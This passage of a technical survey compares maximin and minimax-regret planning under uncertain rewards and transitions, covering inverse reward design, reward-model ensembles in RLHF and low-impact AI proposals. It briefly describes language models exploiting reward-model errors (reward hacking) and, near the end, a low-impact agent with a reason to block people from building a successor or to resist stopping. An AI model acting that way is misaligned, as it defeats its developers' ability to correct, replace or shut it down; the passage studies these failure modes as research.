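where $H$ is the number of steps. It ignores what each action leads to. When the uncertainty is independent across states, actions and time steps, dynamic programming minimises the largest myopic regret over the sample. The shortfall in a state depends only on the rewards in that state, so the worst cases in different states are always compatible. When the uncertainty is coupled, the planner needs a mixed-integer program again and the measure has no computational advantage.

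Minimizing myopic regret can make an agent far too cautious. Ahmed and colleagues give an example with three cells in a row, where only the last has a reward. An agent that stays in the first cell has no myopic regret, because no action there gives a better immediate reward. Its true regret is all the reward it could have collected by moving.

Minimising myopic regret can also make an agent reckless. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 10 now, which leads to an unavoidable loss of 100 at the next step, or decline and get nothing. Without discounting, declining is optimal and has no true regret, but its myopic regret is 10. Taking the reward has a true regret of 90 but no myopic regret, so the agent takes it. Myopic regret can therefore be higher or lower than true regret. The 2013 paper stated that myopic regret never exceeds true regret, which this example contradicts. The 2017 paper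 replaced that statement with bounds in both directions.

The 2017 paper also introduced a local search called one-step regret. It starts with a random policy and improves it one time step at a time. Changing the policy at a single step doesn't affect the chance of reaching each state at that step or the value of each action there, so a linear program can find the best change. The search stops when no single-step change lowers the largest regret by more than a small amount. Changing two steps together might still help, so the policy may not be optimal. The planner can compute the policy's regret in each sampled MDP exactly, but the policy could be either bolder or more timid than the best one.

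In the disaster-rescue task with 100 states, minimising one-step regret produced a policy with a maximum regret of 1.41 in about five and a half minutes. The mixed-integer program for randomised policies had reached 1.43 at its one-hour limit. In an inventory problem with room for 30 items and independent uncertainty, the maximum regret was 1.76 after two minutes for one-step regret, 1.87 after 24 seconds for myopic regret, and 2.01 after an hour for the mixed-integer program. These comparisons favour the fast methods because the mixed-integer program had not finished, so they do not show that minimising an approximate measure gives lower regret than minimising regret exactly.

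### The regret Bellman equation

Myopic regret goes wrong because it ignores the future. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, correct this by comparing each action with the best long-term alternative. They consider tasks in which an agent pays costs until it reaches a goal, without discounting. Let $V^*(s)$ be the lowest expected cost of reaching the goal from state $s$. The gap of an action is the extra cost of taking it once and behaving optimally afterwards:

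$$G(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')-V^*(s)$$

When the MDP is known, a policy's regret equals the expected sum of its gaps. In that sum, each intermediate value $V^*(s')$ is added once and subtracted once, which leaves the policy's expected cost minus the optimal cost.

For a list of possible MDPs, indexed by $q$, Rigter and colleagues turn the sum into a recursion:

$$\rho(s)=\min_a\max_q\Big[G_q(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P_q(s,a,s')\,\rho(s')\Big]$$

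The planner first solves every MDP on the list to find the gaps, then applies value iteration to this equation. The adversary may use a different MDP at each state, so $\rho$ is an upper bound on the resulting policy's largest regret.

The errand example, with rewards treated as negative costs, shows the effect on a coupled set. For each errand, the worst gap is 1 if the agent does the errand and 3 if the agent skips it. The recursion therefore correctly selects doing both errands, but it gives a regret of 2 when the largest regret is 1. It adds the harm of errand 1 under B to the harm of errand 2 under A, the same mistake that led robust value iteration to select doing nothing.

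Rigter and colleagues weaken the adversary by letting it change the MDP only every $n$ steps. The agent commits to a plan for $n$ steps, called an option, and the adversary picks one MDP for all $n$ steps. With $n=2$, the recursion gives the correct regret of 1 for the errands. Multiplying $n$ by a whole number never raises the best achievable bound, and as $n$ grows the problem approaches the original one. Each option requires solving a mixed-integer program whose size can grow exponentially with $n$. The total number of states, however, affects only how many of these programs the planner must solve.

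They also bound how far the one-step version can overestimate a policy's regret. The bound grows with the differences between the MDPs' costs, optimal values and transition probabilities. If only the costs and optimal values differ, it is proportional to the task's expected length, but if the transition probabilities also differ, it contains a term that grows with the square of that length.

Rigter and colleagues tested the method on medical treatment, disaster rescue and underwater glider navigation with 12 hourly forecasts of ocean currents. Longer options lowered regret substantially. In the disaster and glider tasks, the method achieved lower regret than the exact mixed-integer program for deterministic stationary policies when $n$ was large enough. It can do this because the actions within an option may depend on the time step, so it searches a wider class of policies. In the 140-state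 medical task, the mixed-integer program found no solution within ten minutes.

### Independent uncertainty and the claim of exactness

Rigter and colleagues state that the one-step recursion is exact and efficient when the uncertainty is independent across state-action pairs. Engelen and colleagues prove that minimising regret is NP-hard for transition sets with this independence.

The form of the input explains part of the disagreement. Rigter and colleagues use a list of complete MDPs, while Engelen and colleagues describe the set compactly with inequalities. If twenty independent parameters each have two possible values, the list must contain more than a million MDPs. An algorithm that is fast relative to the length of that list may be very slow relative to the compact description, so such an algorithm would not contradict the hardness result. The lack of discounting makes no essential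 difference, because a discounted task is equivalent to one that ends with a fixed probability at every step.

However, the claim of exactness fails even on a short list. Suppose an agent can travel through $x$ or $y$. At $x$ it can pay either a fixed toll of 0.55 or an uncertain toll $c_x$. At $y$ it must pay an uncertain toll $c_y$. Each uncertain toll is 0 or 1, independently of the other, and there are no other costs. The table gives the regret of each plan.

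| Plan | $c_x=0,\ c_y=0$ | $c_x=0,\ c_y=1$ | $c_x=1,\ c_y=0$ | $c_x=1,\ c_y=1$ | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through $x$, uncertain toll | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Through $x$, fixed toll | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Through $y$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | 1 |

The best deterministic plan is to go through $x$ and pay the fixed toll. The recursion gives that plan a regret of 1.1 and the others a regret of 1, so it picks one of the others. At the start, going to $x$ has a gap of 0.55 only if $c_x=1$, since otherwise the agent could pass through $x$ for free. At $x$, paying the fixed toll has a gap of 0.55 only if $c_x=0$. The recursion adds these two gaps even though $c_x$ cannot have both values.

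Rigter and colleagues correctly observe in their proof that, when uncertainties are independent, choosing the parameters pair by pair always produces an MDP in the set. But the gaps are still not independent, because each gap also depends on the optimal values, which depend on parameters at other states. The adversary can therefore assume one toll at $x$ when it computes the gap at the start, and a different toll once the agent arrives.

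The same problem occurs in a single state when policies can be randomised. In the earlier example with one reward between 0 and 3 and another between 1 and 2, choosing between them by a fair coin toss has a maximum regret of 1. The recursion gives 2 for every policy, because it lets the adversary choose different rewards depending on how the coin lands.

The two papers therefore conflict, and the exactness claim is false. The recursion still gives an upper bound, so an agent that uses it to decide whether a plan is acceptable will be too cautious. Its effect on which plan the agent chooses is less predictable. In the toll example, an agent using the recursion chooses a gamble over a fixed toll. The experiments by Rigter and colleagues do not test the exactness claim, because all three tasks have coupled uncertainty.

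### Exact search with KAPS

Lutz and colleagues developed KAPS, an exact search for minimax regret over a finite list of MDPs, which may differ in both rewards and transitions. It can prepare a single policy or several at once. It considers only deterministic stationary policies, so the number of candidate policies is finite.

KAPS uses branch and bound, a method that repeatedly divides the candidates into groups and discards any group that cannot contain an improvement. A group consists of all the policies that respect certain restrictions, such as always taking a given action in a given state. The search handles each group as follows:

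1. It solves each MDP separately under the group's restrictions and compares the result with the unrestricted optimum. The largest loss is a lower bound on the regret of every policy in the group, because a single policy cannot do better in any MDP than a policy made specially for it.
2. If this bound is at least as high as the regret of the best policy found so far, the search discards the group.
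3. Otherwise it averages the rewards and transitions of all the MDPs, solves the resulting average MDP, and computes the solution's true largest regret. This often finds a good policy early.
4. It picks the state that this policy visits most among those without a fixed action, and splits the group in two. One half must take the policy's action there and the other half must not.

In the errand example, each errand is worth +1 under the average of A and B, so KAPS first tries doing both, which has a regret of 1. It then splits the policies by whether they include errand 1. Those that include it lose at least 1 under B, and those that skip it lose at least 3 under A. Neither group can improve on a regret of 1, so KAPS has proved that doing both errands is optimal among deterministic policies without examining the other three.

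Without a time limit, KAPS always finishes with an optimal policy. If it stops early, the lowest bound among the remaining groups shows how far its best policy could be from the optimum. The agent can therefore stop early without misjudging its regret on the listed MDPs, though the list may omit something important.

Lutz and colleagues compared KAPS with earlier methods on 13 problems, with a limit of five minutes each. The table gives the maximum regret for six of them. "Best single" means solving each MDP separately and keeping the solution whose maximum regret is smallest. The myopic method and the regret recursion both used three-step options.

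| Problem (states, actions, MDPs) | Average MDP | Best single | Myopic regret | Regret recursion | Mixed-integer program | KAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management (18, 3, 6) | 5.92 | 5.92 | 31.5 | 5.92 | 5.92 | 5.92 |
| Disaster rescue (32, 8, 12) | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Large disaster rescue (100, 8, 20) | 3.33 | 1.58 | 3.56 | 1.18 | 9.28 | 1.06 |
| Frozen lake, 6 by 6 (36, 4, 5) | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
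| Large maintenance (501, 4, 18) | 63.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Taxi (501, 7, 6) | 35.4 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 38.9 | 21.3 | 12.5 |

KAPS found the policy with the lowest regret, sometimes tied with other methods, on 11 of the 13 problems. On the other two, the mixed-integer program did better by 0.01. KAPS proved its policy optimal on nine problems and the mixed-integer program on three. In the large maintenance problem, both found a policy with a regret of 59.9. KAPS proved it optimal in nine seconds, but after five minutes the mixed-integer program had proved only that no policy had a regret below about 1.3.

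The approximations can also be unreliable. In the power-management problem, minimising myopic regret produced more than five times the regret of every other method. In the taxi problem, the regret recursion did worse than averaging the MDPs, even though its reported regret is always a valid upper bound.

The comparison used only stationary, deterministic policies. The restriction to stationary policies puts the regret recursion at a disadvantage, because Rigter and colleagues attribute much of its success to policies that also depend on the time step. In the maintenance problems, only the rewards are uncertain, through the costs of labour and materials. Minimax regret over a list of possible rewards is an ordinary linear program if the agent may randomise. For the largest maintenance problem, that program has about 2,000 state-action frequencies and 18 regret constraints, and its solution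 has no more regret than the best deterministic policy.

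## What the state-by-state worst case costs in performance

Taking a separate worst case in each state gives a valid guarantee, but exact planning may give a much higher one. In the two-errand task, the robust Bellman recursion guarantees 0 and the exact maximin policy guarantees 2.

### A gap with no upper bound

The gap can be arbitrarily large. Suppose there are $n$ errands and $n$ candidates, and under candidate $i$, errand $i$ is worth $2n$ and every other errand is worth −1. An agent that does all the errands gets $2n-(n-1)=n+1$ whichever candidate is true. No policy can guarantee more, because if all the candidates are equally likely, each errand is worth $(n+1)/n$ on average, and so no policy has an expected return above $n+1$.

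The rectangular hull allows every errand to be worth −1 at the same time, so doing all of them has a worst case of $-n$ and the maximin policy is to do nothing. The agent gives up a guaranteed return of 11 with ten errands and 101 with a hundred.

The gap grows partly because the stakes rise with $n$, since a single errand is worth $2n$. Dividing every value by $2n$ keeps the stakes fixed, and the gap then approaches one half. The agent still gives up everything it could have guaranteed, so the hull policy does not secure any fixed fraction of the exact guarantee. The gap can also grow with fixed stakes if the task gets longer. In the earlier task where half the errands are worth +3 and half −1, the gap equals the number of errands.

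### Regret on the same hull

The hull does not by itself make the agent do nothing. Recall that a minimax-regret agent on the two-errand hull does each errand with probability ¾, which makes its regret the same whether the errand turns out to be good or bad. If an errand can instead gain $h$ or lose $l$, independently of the others, the same condition gives the probability

$$x=\frac{h}{h+l}$$

The table compares the minimax-regret agent with the others on the two errands.

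| Set used for planning | Rule | Behaviour | Return under A or B | Return if both errands do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original candidates | Maximin or minimax regret | Does both errands | 2 | −2 |
| Rectangular hull | Maximin | Does neither | 0 | 0 |
| Rectangular hull | Minimax regret | Does each with probability ¾ | 1.5 | −1.5 |

An agent that minimises its maximum regret recovers three quarters of the performance that the maximin agent loses by planning on the hull. In the larger family it recovers nearly all of it. With ten errands, for example, it does each one with probability 20/21 and earns about 10.5 out of 11. If the agent may not randomise, minimax regret on the two-errand hull selects both errands, with a largest regret of 2, compared with 4 for one errand and 6 for none. This is the same policy that exact planning gives, even though the planner used the hull instead of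 the original set.

Minimax regret does not always make the agent this bold. If an errand could gain 1 or lose 3, the agent would do it with probability ¼. The rule is also usually harder to compute than it is here, since minimax regret is NP-hard in general for independent reward intervals.

### Inverse reward design and the per-step minimum

In an early AI safety experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found an advantage in taking the worst case step by step. They wanted an agent to treat the reward function its designer wrote, called the proxy, as evidence about the true reward function. They assumed that designers tend to write proxies that produce good behaviour in the training environment, which is the one the designer has in mind.

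Rewards in their model are weighted sums of features, such as the type of terrain in a cell. Let $w$ be a possible vector of true weights, and let $\tilde\phi$ be the expected feature totals when an agent optimises the proxy in the training environment. The probability of $w$ given the proxy is then

$$P(w\mid\text{proxy})\;\propto\;\frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

where $P(w)$ is the prior and $\beta$ expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. The term $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every proxy that the designer could have written. It stops the method from favouring weights that make all behaviour look good.

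Computing $Z(w)$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a finite sample of proxies. The other treats the proxy's behaviour in training as a set of expert demonstrations, with more demonstrations for a better designer.

If the training environment contains no lava, the lava total in $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every proxy. The weight on lava then drops out of both the exponential and $Z(w)$, so the agent remains as unsure about lava as it was under the prior. This holds even if a designer who never thought about lava happened to give it a weight in the proxy.

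The test domain, Lavaland, is a grid with dirt, grass, target cells and lava. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test map was 5 per cent lava. In one version, the designer overlooked lava. In another, the agent had two sensors that agreed during training, but lava registered as a target on one and as grass on the other. Two harder versions replaced the terrain labels with 50 numerical measurements per cell. Agents that inferred a range of possible weights and planned cautiously entered lava less often than agents that took the proxy literally. All the methods did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier trained only on the three safe terrains, because it could classify lava as a target.

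To plan cautiously, the agent draws a sample of weight vectors $w_1,\dots,w_N$ and looks for the route with the best worst case. It can take the minimum once for the whole route $\xi$ or separately at each step:

$$\max_{\xi}\;\min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_{\xi}\;\sum_t\;\min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(s_t)$$

The first version applies each weight vector to the whole plan, while the second lets the worst vector change from step to step, as on the rectangular hull. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called the per-step version more conservative, but in a preliminary comparison they found it "substantially more robust" and concluded that the choice between the two versions mattered more than the others they varied.

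They suggested that the small sample was the reason. To be low enough, the per-step minimum requires each dangerous terrain to have a low weight in at least one sampled vector, while the whole-route minimum requires a single vector with low weights for all the dangerous terrains. Suppose there are five unfamiliar terrains, and each sampled vector makes each of them harmful with probability one half, independently. With ten samples, the chance that every terrain is harmful in at least one vector is 99.5 per cent, but the chance that at least one vector makes all five harmful is only 27 per cent. A planner using the whole-route minimum would therefore usually overestimate how well a route crossing all five would do in the worst case.

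This supports the approximation, because a sample leaves out many candidates and the hull of the sample can restore some of them. Here every combination of harmful and harmless terrains is possible, so the hull adds only real candidates. The planner would need dozens of samples for five terrains, and around a million for twenty, to have a good chance of sampling the worst combination directly. In the errand example, by contrast, A and B are the only candidates, so everything the hull adds is false.

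The per-step minimum is also milder in Lavaland than in the errand example. When each cell has a simple terrain label, the worst-case weight can differ between terrains, but all lava cells get the same one because they have the same features.

The evidence is limited, however. The main experiment measured only how often the agent entered lava, so an agent could not score badly by being too cautious. If the preliminary comparison used the same measure, it could not have shown any performance lost by using the per-step minimum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a risk-averse agent also avoids unfamiliar things that may be good, such as a giant pot of gold.

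### Cautious routes and coupled rewards in experiments

A later experiment did measure lost reward. Liampas (2023), in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, put an agent on 12-by-12 grids and let it ask a simulated human which of several reward functions produced the best behaviour. While still learning, the agent planned with reward functions sampled from its current beliefs. Some versions gave each state its lowest reward across 10 or 100 samples. Others gave it the average reward minus a multiple of the variance.

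While the agent was still unsure of the true reward, the cautious planner took very safe routes that earned much less than the best ones. The agent preferred to stay near its starting point when it used either the minimum over 100 samples or a heavy variance penalty. Liampas calls this "blindness to success", because the agent may ignore its goal and remain in states it considers safe. The loss fell sharply once the agent had almost identified the true reward function.

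Such an agent tends to become more cautious as samples are added, because a new sample can lower a state's minimum but never raise it. A small sample therefore limits the agent's caution but also misses some dangers. Liampas got the best balance of reward and certainty with a light variance penalty, not with either minimum. The experiment did not include a minimum over whole routes, so it does not show how much of the caution came from treating states separately and how much from wide uncertainty about the reward.

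For a more direct comparison, Gadot and colleagues generated a random MDP with known transitions and a nominal reward function. They trained one agent on an s-rectangular set, which allowed a Euclidean change of size $\alpha$ at every state, and another on a coupled set, which allowed a change of size $\alpha$ in total. They then drew 1,000 test rewards from a normal distribution, unknown to both agents, in which the rewards of different state-action pairs were correlated.

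The score was the average return over the worst 5 per cent of these draws. The agent trained on the coupled set scored higher and was less sensitive to the choice of $\alpha$. Planning against the larger set therefore lowered performance even in the bad cases it was supposed to protect against.

But the two sets differ in size as well as shape. With 100 states, the rectangular set contains reward functions at a total distance of $10\alpha$ from the nominal one. Gadot and colleagues partly addressed this difference by repeating the test for a range of values of $\alpha$. A stricter test would match the sets by how much of the test distribution they cover.

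Gadot and colleagues also trained agents for two simulated control tasks, driving a car up a hill and walking with a four-legged robot. Each task had a penalty zone whose size changed between training and testing. When the size changed a lot, the agent trained for coupled uncertainty did better than both an ordinary agent and one trained on many versions of the reward. It also did better than the ordinary agent on the original reward, which they compare to earlier findings that regularisation can raise average performance. These tests show that robustness to coupled rewards need not make an agent overly conservative. They do not measure how much performance is lost by assuming rectangularity, because they included no agent trained under that assumption.

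### When every option gets the same worst-case score

Taking the minimum separately for each option can also remove the information needed to choose between them. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a system that samples several responses to a prompt from a language model and must return a good one. A good response has reward 1 and a bad one has reward 0. The system keeps every reward function that both fits its training data and makes at least one of the sampled responses good.

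A natural cautious method scores each response by its lowest reward under any remaining reward function. This sometimes works. In one example, the responses to each prompt have a fixed order, and every reward function accepts all the responses up to some unknown point. The earliest response in the sample must then be good, because otherwise no response in the sample would be. It gets a score of 1, and the system returns it.

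In another example, each prompt has two responses. At every prompt except one, the first response is good and the second may be good or bad. At the exceptional prompt, the second is good and the first may be good or bad, and the system is not told which prompt this is. At any new prompt, some remaining reward function makes the first response bad, and another makes the second bad. Both responses therefore score 0, and the system has no basis for choosing between them.

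The loss here comes from ignoring how the two responses to a prompt are related and how the prompts are related to each other. Suppose there are 100 equally likely prompts and both responses are always available. Taking the worst case separately for each response guarantees nothing. If the planner uses the fact that at least one response to each prompt is good, but treats prompts separately, it can toss a coin and guarantee success half the time. If it also uses the fact that the first response fails on only one prompt, it can always return that response and guarantee success 99 per cent of the time.

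Hanneke and colleagues use the second kind of coupling by learning to compare responses. Their system trains on pairs with one good and one bad response, then compares every pair in the new sample and returns the response with the most wins. If it picks the good response in every mixed pair, the winner must be good, because each good response beats all $B$ bad responses in the sample, while a bad one can beat at most the other $B-1$. They prove that this procedure learns every class of reward functions that any method can learn in their setting.

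### Ensembles of reward models

The same minimum appears in language model training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. With enough training, the language model exploits errors in the reward model, and its score keeps rising even as the quality of its responses falls.

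One defence is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores by taking the average, the minimum, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The ensemble is then a list of candidate objectives, and taking the minimum for each prompt and response gives the worst case over the list's sa-rectangular hull, because a different reward model may supply the lowest score each time. Averaging avoids this problem because returns are linear in the rewards. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) still takes the lowest of several estimated rewards for each prompt and response.

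Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three methods from one formula. An adversary may change the probabilities of the possible rewards $r$ for a response, but must pay for departing from the original ones. The worst-case score is then

$$\tilde r=-\beta\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes the adversary pay more. As $\beta$ grows, the score approaches the average, and as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, it approaches the minimum. If the possible rewards follow a normal distribution, it equals the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$.

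Suppose eight reward models give a response a score of 1 and two give it −1. The average is 0.6 and the minimum is −1. With $\beta=1$, the formula gives about 0.18 and the variance penalty gives 0.28. With $\beta=0.1$, the formula gives about −0.84, but the variance penalty gives −2.6, so a penalty for disagreement can be far more pessimistic than the minimum.

Hahami and colleagues consider the minimum suitable when the reward model might be wrong by any amount. They also cite a 2024 finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that the minimum can do worse than the average when the ensemble is small or its members make similar errors. This is consistent with the Lavaland result, which compared two kinds of minimum. In both cases, a small sample represents the full candidate set poorly.

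*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which cautious ways of combining scores substantially reduced the exploitation of errors, especially when the training labels were noisy. It also notes that reward models trained from different random starting points may still make the same errors. It cites work in which disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to actual error, partly because all the members came from the same language model. If all the members overrate a bad response, their minimum overrates it too, so an ensemble can be too cautious where its members disagree and still not cautious enough where they share a mistake.

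### Worst-case value and worst-case regret in language-model training

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how much the decision rule matters. They use one reward model and assume that, for each prompt, the absolute errors in the model's scores add up to at most $\delta$. The candidate set is therefore rectangular across prompts but coupled among the responses to the same prompt. Because the choice made for one prompt does not affect the others, worst-case regret also splits into a separate problem for each prompt, provided the policy can freely adjust its responses to each prompt.

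Let $\hat r_i$ be the score of response $i$ and $\pi_i$ the probability of giving it. The worst-case value and the worst-case regret are

$$\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i-\delta\max_i\pi_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad \delta+\max_i(\hat r_i-\delta\pi_i)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i$$

The penalty in the first formula depends only on how concentrated the policy is, not on which response has the higher score. Suppose two responses score 2 and 1, and $\delta=2$. The policy with the best worst-case value gives each response with probability ½, while the policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives the higher-scoring response with probability ¾. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as the worst-case-value policy's.

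They trained a language model with half a billion parameters and judged the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. This judge and the training reward model agreed on 85.7 per cent of comparisons. For each method, the table gives the highest score from the judge and the training reward model's score at the same point. Both scores are measured as improvements over the initial model and averaged over five runs. PPO and GRPO are standard training methods that make no allowance for errors in the reward model.

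| Method | Highest score from the judge | Training score at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| Ensemble average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Ensemble average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case regret, basic version | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Worst-case regret, full version | 1.43 | 2.53 |

Optimising worst-case value gave the lowest score in the table, well below training with no protection. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes how too much pessimism can cause this by underrating good policies, so that training excludes them. Switching from value to regret raised the score to 1.17, still slightly below PPO and GRPO. The full version reached 1.43, but it also smooths the worst case over many responses and allows for larger errors as the model moves away from its starting point, so the change of rule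 does not account for the whole improvement. The experiment used a small language model, with another reward model as the judge, so its results may not carry over to larger systems or to human judgements.

This experiment assumed errors that were already independent across prompts, so it does not measure how much performance is lost by replacing a coupled set with its hull. Real reward models probably make related errors, such as overrating long answers to many prompts. A coupled set could represent such errors more closely.

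Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply maximin to a coupled set of this general kind. They start from a proxy reward and a trusted reference policy, and allow every reward function that has a given correlation $\rho$ with the proxy on the states and actions that the reference policy visits. This single condition covers all those states at once. If rewards have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, a policy's worst-case average reward is

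$$\rho m-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{D-m^2}$$

where $m$ is its average proxy reward and $D$ is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far its state-action frequencies are from those of the reference policy. The penalty is zero if the policy changes its frequencies exactly in proportion to the proxy reward, and it grows with any other departure. Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns in several environments than an earlier method that penalises all departures from the reference policy. They also consider a smaller set, in which the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features.

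The formula applies only to states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere the correlation does not constrain the reward, so the adversary can make the reward arbitrarily low, and the maximin agent never tries anything that the reference policy would not have done. The planner takes a single worst case for the whole problem, so this caution comes from the candidate set.

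## When the exact worst case also recommends inaction

Solving the coupled problem exactly can still lead to inaction. In the errand example, this happens again if we add a candidate C under which each errand is worth −1. Every policy that runs errands then has a negative return under C, while doing nothing returns 0 under A, B and C, so doing nothing is the only maximin policy. The planner uses only real candidates and takes one worst case for the whole task, so the inaction comes entirely from the decision rule and the candidate set.

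| Policy | A | B | C | Worst return | Largest regret | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Errand 1 only | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Each errand with probability ¾ | 1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Do both | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 0.67 |

The other two rules recommend running errands. If the agent does each errand with probability $x$, its regret is $3-2x$ under A and B, and $2x$ under C. The larger of these is smallest at $x=\tfrac34$, where both equal 1.5. With a uniform prior, each errand is worth $(3-1-1)/3=\tfrac13$ on average, so an agent that maximises expected value does both. If A and B are equally likely, it does both whenever the probability of C is below one half, while a maximin agent does nothing even if that probability is one in a million.

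### When inaction is a maximin policy

If doing nothing has value zero under every candidate, it is a maximin policy exactly when no policy has a positive return under all of them. Equivalently, doing nothing is optimal under some weighted average of the candidates, because maximin equals minimax once the set includes weighted averages. When such an average exists, the dual weights from the maximin linear program give one.

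In the errand example, all the weight in the average can go on C, but a maximin agent may do nothing even when no candidate gives every errand a negative value. Suppose the only candidates are D, which values the two errands at +1 and −2, and E, which values them at −2 and +1. Their equally weighted average values each errand at −0.5, so a maximin agent runs neither.

Minimax regret recommends inaction less often. As noted earlier, a minimax-regret policy must be optimal under some average of the candidates, so minimax regret can recommend inaction only if some average favours it. Such an average is not enough, because C provides one and the agent still runs errands. With D and E, minimax regret does recommend doing nothing. The two regrets sum to $2+x_1+x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the probabilities of running the two errands, so running either errand pushes the larger regret above 1.

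*Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* (Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2026) studies a more realistic case, in which a policymaker adjusts instruments such as interest rates to bring outcomes such as inflation and unemployment close to their targets. The policymaker has only noisy estimates of what each instrument does, and the loss grows with the square of each miss. If there is more than one target, the only minimax choice is to ignore the estimates and leave policy unchanged. If there is also more than one instrument, inaction is also the only minimax-regret choice. This is because the true effects might be so badly aligned with the targets that reacting to the estimates only adds noise.

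Montiel Olea and colleagues nevertheless advise against doing nothing and recommend a dampened rule, which responds to the estimates less than would be right if those estimates were exact. With one instrument and several targets, the rule's worst-case expected loss is at most 10.4 per cent above the minimum. As the estimates become more precise, the rule approaches the ideal action. The uncertainty in this problem concerns the effects of actions, not the objective, and a planner with uncertain objectives cannot count on the increase in worst-case loss being so small. But the result shows that a policy can come close to the best guarantee while being very different from the policy that attains it.

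### The choice of zero

In the errand example, shifting only the zero point of one candidate can change maximin's choice. If we subtract 5 from every outcome under A, A's returns run from −6 to −2, while B's still run from −1 to 3. The worst case is then always A, so maximin selects errand 1 alone, as it would if A were the only candidate. Minimax regret still recommends both errands.

A shift can just as easily end an agent's inaction. Adding 4 to every outcome under C changes the maximin policy over all three candidates from doing nothing to doing both errands.

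Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran into this problem when they planned cautiously in Lavaland. They describe a choice between two actions whose features have uncertain weights. If the designer encodes the second action's features as all zeros, its return is zero under every weight vector. The cautious agent then takes the second action unless the first is better under every weight vector. If the designer instead encodes the first action's features as zeros, that action becomes the default. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so they conclude that rewards need a reference point.

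They compared three. One gives the starting state a value of zero under every weight vector, which makes the agent tend to stay where it is when the rewards are very uncertain. Another gives zero to the average features the agent would collect by optimising the designer's stated reward in the training environment, so the agent falls back on behaviour that resembles training. The last subtracts a quantity computed from all possible routes $\xi$:

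$$c_i=\log\int\exp\big(w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)\big)\,d\xi$$

This is a soft version of the highest return available under the weights $w_i$. Subtracting it makes the rule resemble minimax regret, which subtracts the highest return itself.

The training reference worked best in their preliminary comparison. They suggest this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, so the agent could usually find a familiar kind of route around the new terrain. They expect the right choice of reference to depend on the situation.

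One proposal for low-impact AI deliberately uses inaction as the reference point. The designer lists the utility functions that might be correct and adjusts each so that its expected value is zero if the agent shuts down immediately. The agent then maximises the lowest expected value on the list. It acts only if some plan has at least as high an expected value as shutting down under every utility function on the list.

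Such an agent can easily meet the condition for inaction and become useless. If the list contains both a utility function and its negative, their average is zero everywhere, and no action can improve on shutting down under both. The guarantee also depends on the agent's information. If the designers know something the agent doesn't, they may see harm in an action that looks harmless to the agent. The agent also has to predict what would happen without it, including which other AI systems people would build.

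If the list includes a mistaken function, people may later discover the mistake and build a successor without that function, which gives the agent a reason to stop them. But the status quo already includes the successor, so blocking it would make things worse than the status quo by the successor's objective. The agent will therefore refrain if that objective is on the list, but has no such reason to hold back if it is missing.

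The designer can try to get more useful behaviour by adding a main objective with a small weight $\varepsilon$. Suppose the main objective in the errand example values each errand at +1. The lowest return always comes from C, so the agent's score is $(\varepsilon-1)(x_1+x_2)$. The agent does nothing while $\varepsilon$ is below 1 and does both errands once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 1, so a small weight has no effect. Adding a main objective can also interfere with shutdown, because an agent that discovers this objective was wrong may try to repair the losses it has caused under the others when its operators would prefer it to stop.

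### The scale of each candidate

Candidates that share a zero can still use different units. Multiplying all of C's values by 10 makes each errand worth −10 under C without changing the order in which C ranks policies. The agent's regret under C becomes $20x$, and the regret-minimising probability falls from ¾ to 3/22, or about 14 per cent. With a uniform prior, each errand is now worth $-\tfrac83$ on average, so the expected-value agent switches from doing both errands to doing neither.

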